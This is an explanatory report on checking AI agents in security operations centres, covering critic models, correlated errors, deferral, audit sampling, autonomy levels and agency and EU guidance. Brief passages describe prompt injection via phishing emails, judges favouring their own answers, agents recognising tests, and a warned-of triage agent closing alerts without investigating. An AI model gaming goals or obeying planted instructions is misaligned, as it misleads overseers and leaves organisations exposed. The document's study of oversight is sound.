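Researchers can test a critic model on thousands of errors without taking up analysts' time. Most of these experiments use exam questions, program code or pairs of chatbot answers instead of security reports. Their percentages may not apply to a SOC's critic, but the reasons critics miss errors probably do.

### How many errors remain

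Let *e* be the share of findings that are wrong, *r* the share of wrong findings that the critic rejects, and *f* the share of right findings that it also rejects. Among the findings it accepts, the share that is wrong is:

*e*(1 − *r*) / [*e*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*)]

Suppose a group of agents produces 4,000 findings and 1,000 of them are wrong (*e* = 25%). A critic that rejects 80% of the wrong findings and 5% of the right ones lets through 200 wrong findings and 2,850 right ones, so 6.6% of the findings it accepts are wrong. If it rejects only 50% of the wrong findings, 500 get through and that share rises to 14.9%.

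If *r* equals *f*, the share stays at 25%, because the critic rejects right and wrong findings equally often. In this example the critic also rejects 150 right findings, and one of them could be the only trace of an intruder.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (*When Does Verification Pay Off?*, 2025) use the same arithmetic to compare critics. Their "verifier gain" is the share of right answers among those the critic accepts, minus the share of right answers before the check. In the example, the gain is 18.4 percentage points for the better critic and 10.1 for the worse one. Lu and colleagues recommend this measure over the critic's accuracy, which did not reliably predict how much a critic improved the final answers.

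### CriticGPT and what came after it

In an early experiment at OpenAI, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to help human reviewers by pointing out faults in code written by ChatGPT (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The critics caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code, but they also reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones, so adding a person lowered *f* in the formula without much change in *r*.

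CriticGPT was closely related to the model it reviewed. Researchers have since measured how much that matters and found that even models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. No people read the critiques in those experiments, so the results don't show whether a person working with a current critic would still have the same advantage.

### Different models, the same mistakes

A critic may have learned the same misconception in training as the model it checks. It may also receive only the evidence the first model selected, or instructions that push it towards the same answer.

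In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues checked whether 71 models made the same errors on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, as did accurate models from different companies.

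Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families a task closer to a critic's, which was to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as right if it matched the majority view of 100 people. All nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and their shared answer was right 90.9% of the time. Nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. People disagreed about many of these items, so some of the models' errors may be defensible readings.

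The following formula estimates how many independent votes a panel is worth, where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors:

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

With *ρ* at 0.391, Kohli's nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones.

Newer models are more accurate, but their remaining errors overlap even more. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers in 400 cases. Each was right 91–93% of the time. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three together provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Two of them made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

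These figures give a rough idea of *r*. Suppose one model gives a verdict, a second answers the same question, and the verdict passes only if they agree. If each is right 92% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, the second model catches about 40% of the first one's errors. The share of wrong verdicts falls from 8% before the check to about 5% of those that pass. If their errors were independent, the share would fall to 0.8%.

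When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for question difficulty, the correlation between leading models hardly changed on this test. Difficulty could have explained some of the overlap, because every model is more likely to get hard questions wrong. Mistakes in the answer key could also cause overlap, since three judges who all give the right answer would appear to share an error if the key is wrong. Hossain and colleagues found that such mistakes had little effect on ten weaker judges, but they could matter more for models that are wrong only 8% of the time. If 2% of the key were wrong, about a quarter of those models' apparent errors could be right answers.

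### A model that reviews its own work

The simplest critic is the model that wrote the finding, given a new prompt asking it to check. Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine sets of problems and found that this self-checking gave the smallest gains. Critics from the same model family gave slightly larger gains, and critics from a different family gave the largest. Stronger models were more likely than weaker ones to accept wrong answers that they or models from the same family had written.

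One possible reason is that newer models already check their work as they answer, so a second check by the same model may find few remaining errors. Lu and colleagues searched for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of answers from the Qwen3 models and 73% of those from DeepSeek's models, but in 1–2% of answers from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families.

A model can also be more lenient with its own errors than with other models' errors. *Verification Mirage* (2026) describes a test in which six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had written them. The models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers, even after the researchers adjusted for how lenient each model was in general.

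Other experiments also found that judges favour related or similar models. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared four families of open models over 9,312 judgements, and each family's judges favoured that family's answers by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that judges also gave higher marks to unrelated models whose answers tended to match their own, even after adjusting for accuracy. In one case, a large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model right 71% of the time and a larger Llama model right 67% of the time, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

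### A different or stronger critic

These results support using a critic from another model family, but choosing a model from a different company does not ensure that its errors will be different. In Hossain's test, leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models.

The correlation between leading models and small open ones was only 0.07. By the same rough calculation, a leading model would catch about 86% of a small model's errors. This supports Slack's use of stronger models to check cheaper ones, provided the two differ as much as these did. Much of the benefit arises because the stronger model answers more questions correctly. The benefit shrinks if the cheaper models are later upgraded to ones that resemble the critic.

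How much a critic helps also depends on the type of claim. Lu and colleagues found larger gains on mathematics and logic puzzles than on questions of fact, because checking a fact takes much the same knowledge as supplying it. A critic can check the order of events in a log by comparing timestamps, but checking which group carried out an attack requires knowledge of that group or a source to consult, and a critic that shares the first model's misconception has neither.

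### Why more critics may not help

If two critics made independent errors, the second would reject most of the wrong findings that the first accepted. In the example with 4,000 findings, adding a second critic with *r* = 80% and *f* = 5% would reduce the share of accepted findings that were wrong from 6.6% to 1.5%. If the second critic missed exactly the same wrong findings as the first but rejected different right ones, that share would rise slightly, to 6.9%.

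Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, analyzes the cases between these extremes. The errors that one critic misses are the ones a similar critic is most likely to miss, so each further check removes a smaller share of the remaining errors. In Han's example, half of the answers are wrong, and the critics miss 30% of errors on average but never reject a right answer. After five independent checks, 99.8% of accepted answers would be right, compared with 95.3% if the checks had a correlation of 0.3.

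Some errors may get past every critic of a certain kind. If a tenth of the wrong findings in the 4,000 were errors of this sort, at least 3.2% of accepted findings would be wrong however many such critics the team added. Han also shows that if critics reject enough correct answers, adding more critics can make the result worse. This is theory tested on simulated data, but measurements of repeated votes are consistent with it. In an exploratory analysis, *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) estimates that 16 votes from one model were equivalent to only 1.9 to 2.6 independent votes.

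Majority votes have the same weakness. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting does not show which one. A SOC that decides by counting how many agents agree would have the same problem.

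### How instructions affect caution

A critic given the same instructions as the agent it checks may lose caution in the same way. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) gave four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5, descriptions of two things that occurred together, without enough evidence that one had caused the other. The models withheld judgement on the cause in 92–100% of trials when prompted for academic scrutiny, but in only 7–18% when prompted for practical business advice.

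Okumura then asked the same models to reconsider their advice in terms of cause and effect, and 71–100% of the answers became suitably cautious. So a model can have the knowledge to object but not use it until it is prompted to. Self-review helped a great deal here, but the prompt named the type of error to look for, which a SOC cannot always do in advance. A critic asked to help finish a useful incident report may need a separate instruction to check whether the evidence supports the stated cause.

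### False reports from a code-analysis tool

In *Trusting the Tool* (October 2026), Liu and Gao tested how models treat a tool's reports when they can check the evidence themselves. The models audited functions, which are short units of code, for security flaws. They also received notes from a static-analysis tool, which examines code without running it. Such notes can warn that a safety check is missing or give an assurance that it is present.

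Liu and Gao used 916 pairs of functions, each with a vulnerable version and a repaired one. They ran 16,572 audits with 11 model configurations from four vendors. For some audits they replaced true notes with false ones about the same operations, so that any change in the verdict came from the false information:

- A false assurance claimed that a vulnerable function had the safety check it lacked. One example cited a check on line 12, where the code contained only an instruction to return an error value.
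- A false alarm claimed that a repaired function lacked a check it actually had.

False assurances reduced accuracy more than false alarms did. The model deepseek-chat found 75% of the vulnerable functions with true notes and 64% with false assurances. Liu and Gao later repeated the test on seven more models, and four did significantly worse with false assurances, by 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly reduce the accuracy of any of the 11 configurations. They raised deepseek-chat's accuracy on repaired functions from 67% to 79%, apparently because the model searched for the supposedly missing check and found it.

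The models' written answers fit this explanation. deepseek-chat disputed at least 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances, although qwen-plus disputed assurances more often than alarms. When Liu and Gao separately asked deepseek-chat to check each note, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. It could detect most of the false assurances but often did not look for them during an audit.

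The *f* for warnings was also high in this separate check, where deepseek-chat wrongly refuted 45% of true warnings, compared with 2% of true assurances. A SOC that used such a checker to delete findings could lose nearly half of its correct warnings.

A SOC's critic also receives reassuring claims, such as "the firewall blocked the connection" or "there were no other logins". If it accepts them as readily as these code auditors did, it will miss the errors that lead to false negatives. The university analysts might not catch those errors either, since they accepted all of the Companion's benign verdicts.

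### Which interventions helped

Liu and Gao tried eight ways to make the models more careful. Rewriting each assurance as a claim "to verify" looked best at first, raising deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances from 64% to 82%. On new functions, accuracy rose only from 38% to 45%, which could have been chance. A SOC that tests several prompts on the same past cases and keeps the best one could be misled in the same way.

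Printing the cited line of code beside the note did not help, even when the line plainly contradicted the note. Removing all assurances did not help either, and it made the model miss more flaws when the notes were true. Asking the model for its own verdict before showing it the notes also did little against false assurances.

The most successful method used two model calls. The first checked each note against the code and quoted the line that confirmed or contradicted it. The second audited the code using the confirmed notes and a separate list of the contradicted ones. In a test on 300 new pairs, with the method and hypothesis fixed beforehand, accuracy under false assurances rose from 54% to 66%, and accuracy did not fall when the notes were true. For qwen-plus, the rise under false assurances from 78% to 84% was not statistically significant. In earlier trials, showing the contradicted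 notes as contradicted worked better than deleting them.

The false notes were artificial, and a careful reader could disprove each one from the function alone. A mistaken finding in a SOC may be harder to disprove, because the evidence could be in a log that nobody searched.

### Raw evidence and fixed checks

The code auditors always had the code, so access to raw evidence did not by itself make them check it. Slack's Critic can also open the evidence, but the benefit depends on how often it does so for findings that seem reassuring. A team could require the critic to quote the log entry that supports each finding before scoring it.

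Ordinary software can do part of this without a language model. It can look up a cited log line by its identifier and compare the time, address and user with those in the finding. This would catch almost every invented citation and should rarely reject a real one, unless the log has been deleted or its format has changed. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 wrong findings in the example cite nonexistent log lines, and the critic catches half of every kind of error. A lookup before the critic's review would reduce the share of accepted findings that are wrong from 14.9% to 10.9%.

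Such a check is useful only if agents make the errors it looks for. In a preliminary experiment, Liu and Gao used software to check 337 statements by deepseek-chat about program structure and found no errors. In a separate trial with security audits, the model's mistakes were mainly omissions and bad judgements, which a lookup cannot catch.

Repeating a task in a different form can also expose errors. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), models translated descriptions of programs into formal specifications, which software can check for equivalence. Two wrong translations shared the same wrong meaning less often when they were in different formal languages. The rate fell from 25.2% to 21.9% on one set of tasks and from 10.1% to 5.7% on another. A SOC could similarly check a claim about a login against network records as well as the login log, though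 this experiment does not show how much that would help.

None of these experiments compared all the designs on the same security findings. The table shows how each design would probably handle two errors. In one, a finding cites a log line that does not exist. In the other, an agent reports "no other logins" after searching only one of the three relevant days.

| Design | Log line that does not exist | Search that covered too few days |
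|---|---|---|
| Same model rereads the finding | Likely to accept it if it sounds plausible | Likely to accept it |
| Different or stronger model rereads the finding | May doubt it but cannot confirm the error | May ask about the dates |
| Critic can open searches and results | Catches it if it opens the result | Catches it if it checks the dates |
| Software looks up each citation | Catches it | Accepts it, because the search really returned nothing |

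Another rule could compare the search dates with the incident dates, but someone would have to foresee that mistake and write the rule. The critic is more useful for errors that nobody foresaw. The lookup takes little enough computation to run on every finding, so the critic can spend more time on questions that need judgement.

A team should measure *r* on errors that its own agents have made. Han warns that a critic may be excellent at catching made-up errors and still miss the ones its partner model tends to produce. The team could use a sample graded by analysts to calculate *r* separately for findings that point to an attack and those that point away from one, since a single average could hide that a critic catches false alarms but approves findings that wrongly rule out an attack.

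## How much checking is enough: autonomy levels, deferral and sampling

Critic agents let some wrong findings through, and human reviewers miss some of those. More checking would catch more errors, but analysts don't have time to reinvestigate every alert, so a SOC has to decide where to use their time. It can set a level of autonomy for each type of task, have the system send analysts the cases it is least sure about, or have analysts review a sample of the alerts that agents have closed.

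### Five levels of autonomy

Mohsin and colleagues propose a scale for setting such rules, inspired by the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. Each level covers a range of values for autonomy, *A*, which runs from 0 (people do everything) to 1 (the system does everything).

| Level | *A* | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: Manual | About 0 | Collects logs | Investigate every alert and carry out every response |
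| 1: AI-assisted | 0.2–0.4 | Ranks alerts and recommends steps | Make every decision |
| 2: Semi-autonomous | 0.4–0.6 | Handles routine detection and prepares responses | Approve critical actions before they take effect |
| 3: Conditionally autonomous | 0.7–0.8 | Carries out defined tasks and flags unusual cases | Supervise and step in when necessary |
| 4: Fully autonomous | 0.9–1.0 | Detects, contains and recovers from attacks | Set policy and audit decisions afterwards |

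Suppose monitoring software finds malware on a critical server, and the obvious response is to disconnect the server. At Level 1, the system recommends this and an analyst does it. At Level 2, the system prepares the disconnection and waits for an analyst's approval. At Level 3, it disconnects the server while an analyst supervises and can reverse the decision. At Level 4, an analyst may first learn of the disconnection in an audit. Mohsin and colleagues place critical servers at Level 2, which also lets the system isolate ordinary machines without approval.

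A person is in the loop at Level 2 and on the loop at Level 3. Mohsin and colleagues use these terms more loosely, and their heading for Level 3 includes "Human-in-the-Loop". A SOC that adopts the scale should write down which actions wait for approval, because the level's name does not make this clear.

### A formula for autonomy

The scale comes with a formula:

*A* = 1 − (*λ*₁*C* + *λ*₂*R*)(1 − *T*)

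Here *C* is the task's complexity, *R* its risk and *T* the analysts' trust in the system, all between 0 and 1. The weights *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ set how much complexity and risk matter. The human share of the work is 1 − *A*.

Mohsin and colleagues give no values for the weights, so the numbers here are invented. For the server, let complexity be 0.5, risk 0.9 and both weights 0.5. If trust is 0.4, autonomy is 1 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.58, which is Level 2. If trust rises to 0.6, autonomy becomes 0.72, which is Level 3, and the system no longer waits for approval even though the server is as important as before.

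If trust reaches 1, autonomy is also 1, however risky the task. This would be less of a problem if trust depended only on accuracy, but it has a formula of its own:

*T* = *α*₁*E* + *α*₂*P* + *α*₃(1 − *U*)

*E* is how well the system explains itself, *P* is its past performance and *U* is its uncertainty. The three weights add up to 1. With equal weights, a system with excellent explanations (*E* = 1), no apparent uncertainty (*U* = 0) and a poor record (*P* = 0.4) would still have a trust score of 0.8. Language models can explain wrong answers persuasively and confidently, so the formula could give a lot of autonomy to an unreliable system. A SOC could prevent this by setting a maximum autonomy level for each risky action, regardless of the trust score.

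The thresholds are also proposals, and they leave gaps. A score of 0.65, for example, belongs to no level. Mohsin and colleagues suggest 0.8–1.0 for blocking an address already known to be malicious, 0.4–0.7 for classifying phishing emails with human review, and 0.1–0.3 for investigating an attack on a previously unknown software flaw. These ranges are reasonable, but they come from the researchers' judgement rather than measured error rates at each level.

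### A simulated attack on a port

Mohsin and colleagues illustrate the scale with exercises between teams of four attackers and ten defenders on a simulated seaport of 55 virtual machines. The attackers tried to falsify readings from sensors that measure the depth of the shipping channel, interfere with a conveyor belt that loads iron ore, and disrupt a driverless train that brings material to the port.

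The defenders used CyberAlly, an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT models, to sort alerts, search logs and propose responses in a chat channel. It worked mainly at Level 2, so analysts had to approve major actions. As they came to trust it, they let it handle some low-risk tasks under supervision.

Mohsin and colleagues report that the share of false positives fell from 70% to 35%, investigation time from three hours to one, and average response time from eight hours to 90 minutes. But they do not describe a control group, so some of the improvement could come from the defenders' growing experience. Analysts also had to reverse some unintended blocks.

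The exercises show that a team can work with an assistant at Level 2. They did not measure the formula's weights or compare the same task at different levels, so they cannot show whether 0.6 is a better threshold than 0.5 or 0.7 for removing the approval requirement.

### Learning to defer

A fixed autonomy level treats all alerts of the same type alike, although some are much harder than others. In learning to defer, a system learns to make the easy decisions itself and pass the rest to a person. One model predicts the answer, and a second part decides whether to accept that prediction or defer to an expert.

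The simplest form of deferral uses a confidence threshold. For example, if at least three of four models agree on how to classify an alert, the system accepts their answer, and otherwise an analyst decides. This works only if the models tend to disagree when they are wrong, because no analyst sees the alert when they share a mistake. Confidence scores can also mislead analysts. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) reports that poorly aligned scores can increase the number of missed attacks even when the detection model stays the same.

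Tariq, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2024) proposed a deferral framework for SOCs and other settings. It also covers cases an expert cannot settle alone.

Jalalvand, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres*, tested a system that keeps learning when to defer. It uses conventional machine learning instead of a language model, and processes each alert in stages:

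1. Four classifiers jointly rate the alert as critical, high, medium, low or normal (harmless).
2. If an analyst has already rated an identical alert, the system uses that rating.
3. Otherwise, a deferral agent either accepts the classifiers' rating or sends the alert to an analyst.
4. The analyst's answer goes into the store of rated alerts and helps the deferral agent improve.

The simulation covered 12 weeks of work at an average of 400 alerts an hour, using two public network traffic datasets, UNSW-NB15 and CICIDS2017. One simulated analyst had 48 minutes an hour for reviews, which took from one minute for a harmless alert to 4.5 minutes for a critical one. The analyst therefore had time to review about ten critical alerts an hour.

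| Critical alerts | UNSW-NB15 | CICIDS2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Rated correctly by the classifiers alone | 84.1% | 62.4% |
| Rated correctly with a fixed threshold | 86.4% | 60.0% |
| Rated correctly with learned deferral | 97.7% | 100% |
| Share that learned deferral reached | 99.7% | 63% |

The accuracy figures for both deferral methods cover only the alerts they reached before the analyst's time ran out. The dataset's correct answers stood in for the analyst's ratings, so those ratings were never wrong. Real analysts make mistakes, and a wrong rating in the store would affect every identical alert that followed. Jalalvand and colleagues acknowledge both problems and suggest having several analysts review a rating before the system stores it.

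### The alerts that deferral did not reach

Learned deferral did well on UNSW-NB15 partly because the classifiers had identified every harmless alert correctly, so the researchers could leave those alerts out of the deferral step. This reduced the step's load from 400 alerts an hour to about 45. The analyst's workload also fell over time, from 16 deferred alerts an hour to 10. But a working SOC cannot know in advance that all its "harmless" labels are right, and it needs to find any attack mislabelled as harmless.

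On CICIDS2017, the deferral step covered only 10% of all alerts, including 348 of the 553 critical ones. Jalalvand and colleagues assume that the classifiers' average accuracy of 62.4% applies to the other 205 critical alerts, which would mean the system rated about 86% of all critical alerts correctly.

The true figure may be much lower because the system sorts alerts by the classifiers' rating and starts with the most serious. A critical attack that the classifiers have labelled "normal" therefore goes to the back of the queue, where the analyst is least likely to reach it. In the error comparison, the classifiers labelled all 21 of the critical alerts they got wrong as "normal".

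The totals fit this explanation. The classifiers were right about roughly 345 critical alerts, close to the 348 that the deferral step reached. If the two groups are mostly the same alerts, deferral contributed little to the 100% score, and the system rated only about 63% of all critical alerts correctly. The published totals are not enough to confirm this, but a SOC with a similar setup should check what happens to alerts at the back of the queue.

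### How rewards shape deferral

The deferral agent learns from a reward after each decision. It gets 9 points for deferring a critical alert that the classifiers had misrated, and loses 5 for deferring an alert they had rated correctly. It gets nothing when it accepts a rating.

Suppose an alert has a probability *p* of being a misrated critical attack, and otherwise its rating is right. The expected reward for deferring it is:

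9*p* − 5(1 − *p*) = 14*p* − 5

This is positive only if *p* is above about 36%. If an alert had a 20% chance of being a wrongly rated critical attack, the agent would get a better immediate reward by leaving it alone. Most SOCs would want an analyst to see that alert. Jalalvand and colleagues say that teams can change the values. A team that cared more about missed attacks would raise the reward or reduce the penalty, but it would then need more analyst time.

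The zero reward for accepting a rating creates another problem, because the agent gets the same score whether the rating was right or wrong. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies this problem for language models that pass cases to experts with limited time. The system receives feedback only on the cases it defers, and that feedback arrives late. If it wrongly accepts a certain kind of attack as harmless, it may keep doing so because it receives no feedback on the cases it accepts.

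A SOC can reduce this risk by also reviewing some of the alerts that the system was confident enough to close.

### Auditing a sample of closed alerts

Suppose an agent closes 10,000 alerts and ten of them were real attacks. An analyst reviews 300 chosen at random. At five minutes each, this takes 25 hours. Each attack has a 3% chance of being in the sample, so the chance that the sample includes at least one is:

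1 − 0.97^10 ≈ 26%

The audit will therefore probably include none of the ten attacks. If the analyst recognises only two-thirds of the attacks they review, the chance of finding one falls to about 18%. For a 95% chance of including at least one, the analyst would have to review about 2,590 alerts, which would take 216 hours.

An audit that finds nothing still provides some information. If a share *p* of the closed alerts were attacks, the chance of seeing none in a sample of *n* would be about (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean sample:

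*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If an analyst checks a sample of 300 closed alerts and finds no attacks, the SOC can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of all the closed alerts were attacks. With 10,000 closed alerts, that could still mean 100 missed attacks, so a clean audit of this size is weak reassurance. It also assumes that the analyst would have recognised an attack in the sample.

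Whether a larger audit is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed attack would do. Reviewing all 10,000 alerts would take 833 hours, or about 83 hours for each of the ten attacks. That effort may be justified if it prevents a serious breach, but a SOC that uses agents because it is short of analysts is unlikely to have that much time to spare.

A team can find more attacks in the same time if it knows where they are likely to be. Suppose half of the ten attacks are among 1,000 alerts with warning signs, such as an empty search result or an administrator's account. If the analyst picks all 300 alerts from this group, each of the five attacks has a 30% chance of being picked, and the chance that the sample includes at least one attack rises from 26% to 83%.

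However, this audit does not examine the other 9,000 alerts, which contain the attacks that nobody thought to look for. The team could take 200 alerts from the suspicious group and 100 at random from the rest. This would still give about a 69% chance of including an attack and would occasionally expose a kind of error that has no known warning sign. The random sample could also give a deferral system the feedback it otherwise lacks.

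### Planting attacks to measure misses

An audit of closed alerts estimates how many of them were attacks, but it does not directly show what share of all attacks the agent missed. Ten missed attacks would be a 50% miss rate if the agent had escalated ten other attacks, but 5% if it had escalated 190.

A SOC can measure the agent's miss rate by planting attacks and counting how many the agent escalates. The security team might run harmless versions of known techniques on its own machines or replay logs from old incidents. If the agent catches all *n* attacks, the same formula gives an upper limit on its miss rate. Catching all 59 supports a miss rate below 5% at 95% confidence, because an agent that missed 5% of attacks would have less than a 5% chance of catching them all (0.95^59 ≈ 4.8%).

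A stricter limit requires more planted attacks. To support a miss rate below 2%, the usual tolerance for alert filters, the team would need to plant 149 attacks and the agent would have to catch them all. To support a miss rate below 5%, the team would need 59 attacks if the agent caught them all, or 93 if it missed one.

The formula also applies to published results. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), Claude 4.5 Sonnet correctly identified all 50 real attacks and 46 of the 50 false positives in one set of 100 alerts. If new attacks resembled those 50, this would support a miss rate below about 5.8%. A second set had only five real attacks, so even a perfect score would be consistent with missing up to 45% of attacks.

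All these limits depend on the planted attacks resembling real ones. If all 59 used the same technique, they would show little beyond the agent's ability to recognise that technique. AIDA's test had a similar weakness, since nearly all of its attack alerts came from two rules. A useful set would cover different techniques, machines and times of day, and would include attacks that look like ordinary work.

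The agent should also not be able to recognise a test, for instance from an account called "redteam". Some planted attacks should go through the whole process, including the analyst's review, because a SOC needs to know what the agent and the analyst miss together. The person running the test has to keep a list of the planted attacks so that nobody shuts down a real server in response.

Planting 59 attacks takes less review time than auditing a random sample of 300 closed alerts, and it gives direct evidence about missed attacks. But the team can plant only attacks it has thought of, so random audits are still worth some of the analysts' time.

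### Whether a person should approve a response

Several designs let agents take some response actions themselves and require approval for others.

*AgentSOC* (2026) divides actions by their likely effect on the business. It sends high-impact responses to an analyst and carries out lower-risk ones automatically after a trial run that changes nothing. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) divides them by whether staff can undo them. Its agent may isolate an email or end a login session, but needs permission to wipe data or destroy a credential. For each action, the agent must also write an undo script that an analyst can run with one click. Before containing an attack, it tries the command on a simulated copy of the network to see what else might fail.

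An agent should be allowed to act without approval only if the action is both easy to undo and unlikely to do much harm before someone undoes it. An action may meet only one of these conditions. Disconnecting a hospital's server is reversible, because staff can reconnect it, but patients may suffer in the meantime. Deleting a single file may affect hardly anyone but be permanent.

The main objection to approval is that it takes time. At the supercomputing centre, the download began two minutes after the attacker connected, so an analyst who took ten minutes to answer a request would have been too late to prevent it. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber intelligence agency, says attackers now use AI to develop attacks faster and launch them at scale, so this problem may grow.

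Approval also fails if a busy analyst grants requests without reading them, but limits on permissions still work. The university's read-only Companion, for example, could not have disconnected a machine by mistake.

An agent with permission to disconnect infected laptops can also disconnect healthy ones, perhaps because an attacker has planted misleading text in a log. To limit the damage, a SOC could cap the number of machines an agent may disconnect in an hour and bar it from disconnecting important servers.

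Whether to wait for approval in a particular case depends on the chance that the alert is real. Let *p* be that chance, *D* the damage a real attack does while an analyst decides, and *F* the cost of disconnecting a healthy machine. If the analyst would then decide correctly, acting at once is better when:

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *D*)

If the delay does ten times as much harm as a needless disconnection, the agent should act at once when the chance of an attack is above about 9%. In the earlier example where 1% of alerts were actionable, only about 5% of the alerts CORTEX escalated were real. That is below the threshold, so a SOC would do better to have an analyst check those alerts first. It should let the agent act on a type of alert that is right half of the time.

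The agent can also act first and ask for approval immediately afterwards. It might disconnect a laptop within seconds and give an analyst half an hour to confirm or reverse the decision. This limits the attacker's time and the owner's inconvenience, provided an analyst is available to respond.

Companies that sell automated response products have a financial interest in persuading customers that people are too slow. Jalalvand and colleagues list products from Palo Alto Networks, Splunk and Trend Micro among those that already prioritise alerts with little or no analyst involvement. Attackers' speed is a real problem, but vendors should still have to show how often their products disconnect the wrong machine.

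Interviews by Thurner and colleagues found that SOC staff are mostly cautious about letting a model act alone, but many SOCs may not have formal rules about it yet. Most respondents to the 2026 SANS survey had not made AI part of a defined workflow, though that result does not show which actions teams let AI take without approval.

### What national cyber agencies advise

On 1 May 2026, six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint guidance on AI agents in general, not only those used in security work. The US National Security Agency was one of the six, according to a notice from CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency.

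The agencies advise organisations to introduce agents gradually and limit them to low-risk tasks, according to a summary by the Australian Signals Directorate (2026). They also want continuous monitoring and strict limits on permissions. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, reports that the guidance calls for human approval "where the cost of error is high". Its examples are resetting a system, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records.

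The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) warns that attackers can plant instructions for an agent, for example in a phishing email that causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware. A SOC agent is unusually exposed because its job includes reading attackers' emails and files. Limiting its permissions reduces the damage if such an instruction works.

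Two later notices from the Australian Signals Directorate are more specific. In July 2026, it encouraged organisations to keep exploring AI for cyber defence, starting with clearly defined, lower-risk uses. It recommended giving agents only the permissions they need and requiring human approval for high-impact or sensitive actions. In August, it warned that agents may find shortcuts that technically achieve a goal but conflict with what the user wanted. A triage agent told to reduce the number of open alerts could close them without investigating them properly.

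Some official guidance allows agents to act without advance approval. The *Agentic AI addendum introduction*, part of a technical standard for government agencies from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, lists human-on-the-loop supervision as an example of acceptable oversight. In this arrangement, the system runs by itself while people watch and intervene when necessary. The standard also requires reasoning logs that people can review and audit.

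These documents all recommend matching oversight to the possible harm, but the published advice gives no error rate below which an agent is safe enough to act alone. A SOC has to choose that rate and measure whether its agent meets it.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its strictest requirements for permitted systems on those it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires companies to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people responsible must be able to:

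- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
- interpret the system's output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system;
- stop the system safely.

Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve every decision. Oversight has to fit the system's risks, autonomy and setting of use. A human-on-the-loop arrangement could therefore satisfy the article if the supervisor has the information and the power to intervene.

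Many SOC tools will not have to meet these requirements. The Act treats AI as high-risk when it is a safety component of critical infrastructure such as water, electricity or important digital services. Recital 55 excludes components used solely for cybersecurity from this definition, and its examples of safety components are water-pressure monitoring and fire-alarm controls in data centres. An agent that only investigates security alerts at a power company would therefore normally fall outside this category, even though a missed attack there could be serious.

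The exclusion concerns only critical infrastructure and is not a general exemption for security software. It also appears in a recital, which helps courts interpret the Act but does not create binding rules. The Act has a separate high-risk category for AI that monitors and evaluates employees' behaviour, so a company that used a security tool for that purpose could have to follow Article 14.

The high-risk requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them (National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, including critical infrastructure and employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety laws already regulate.
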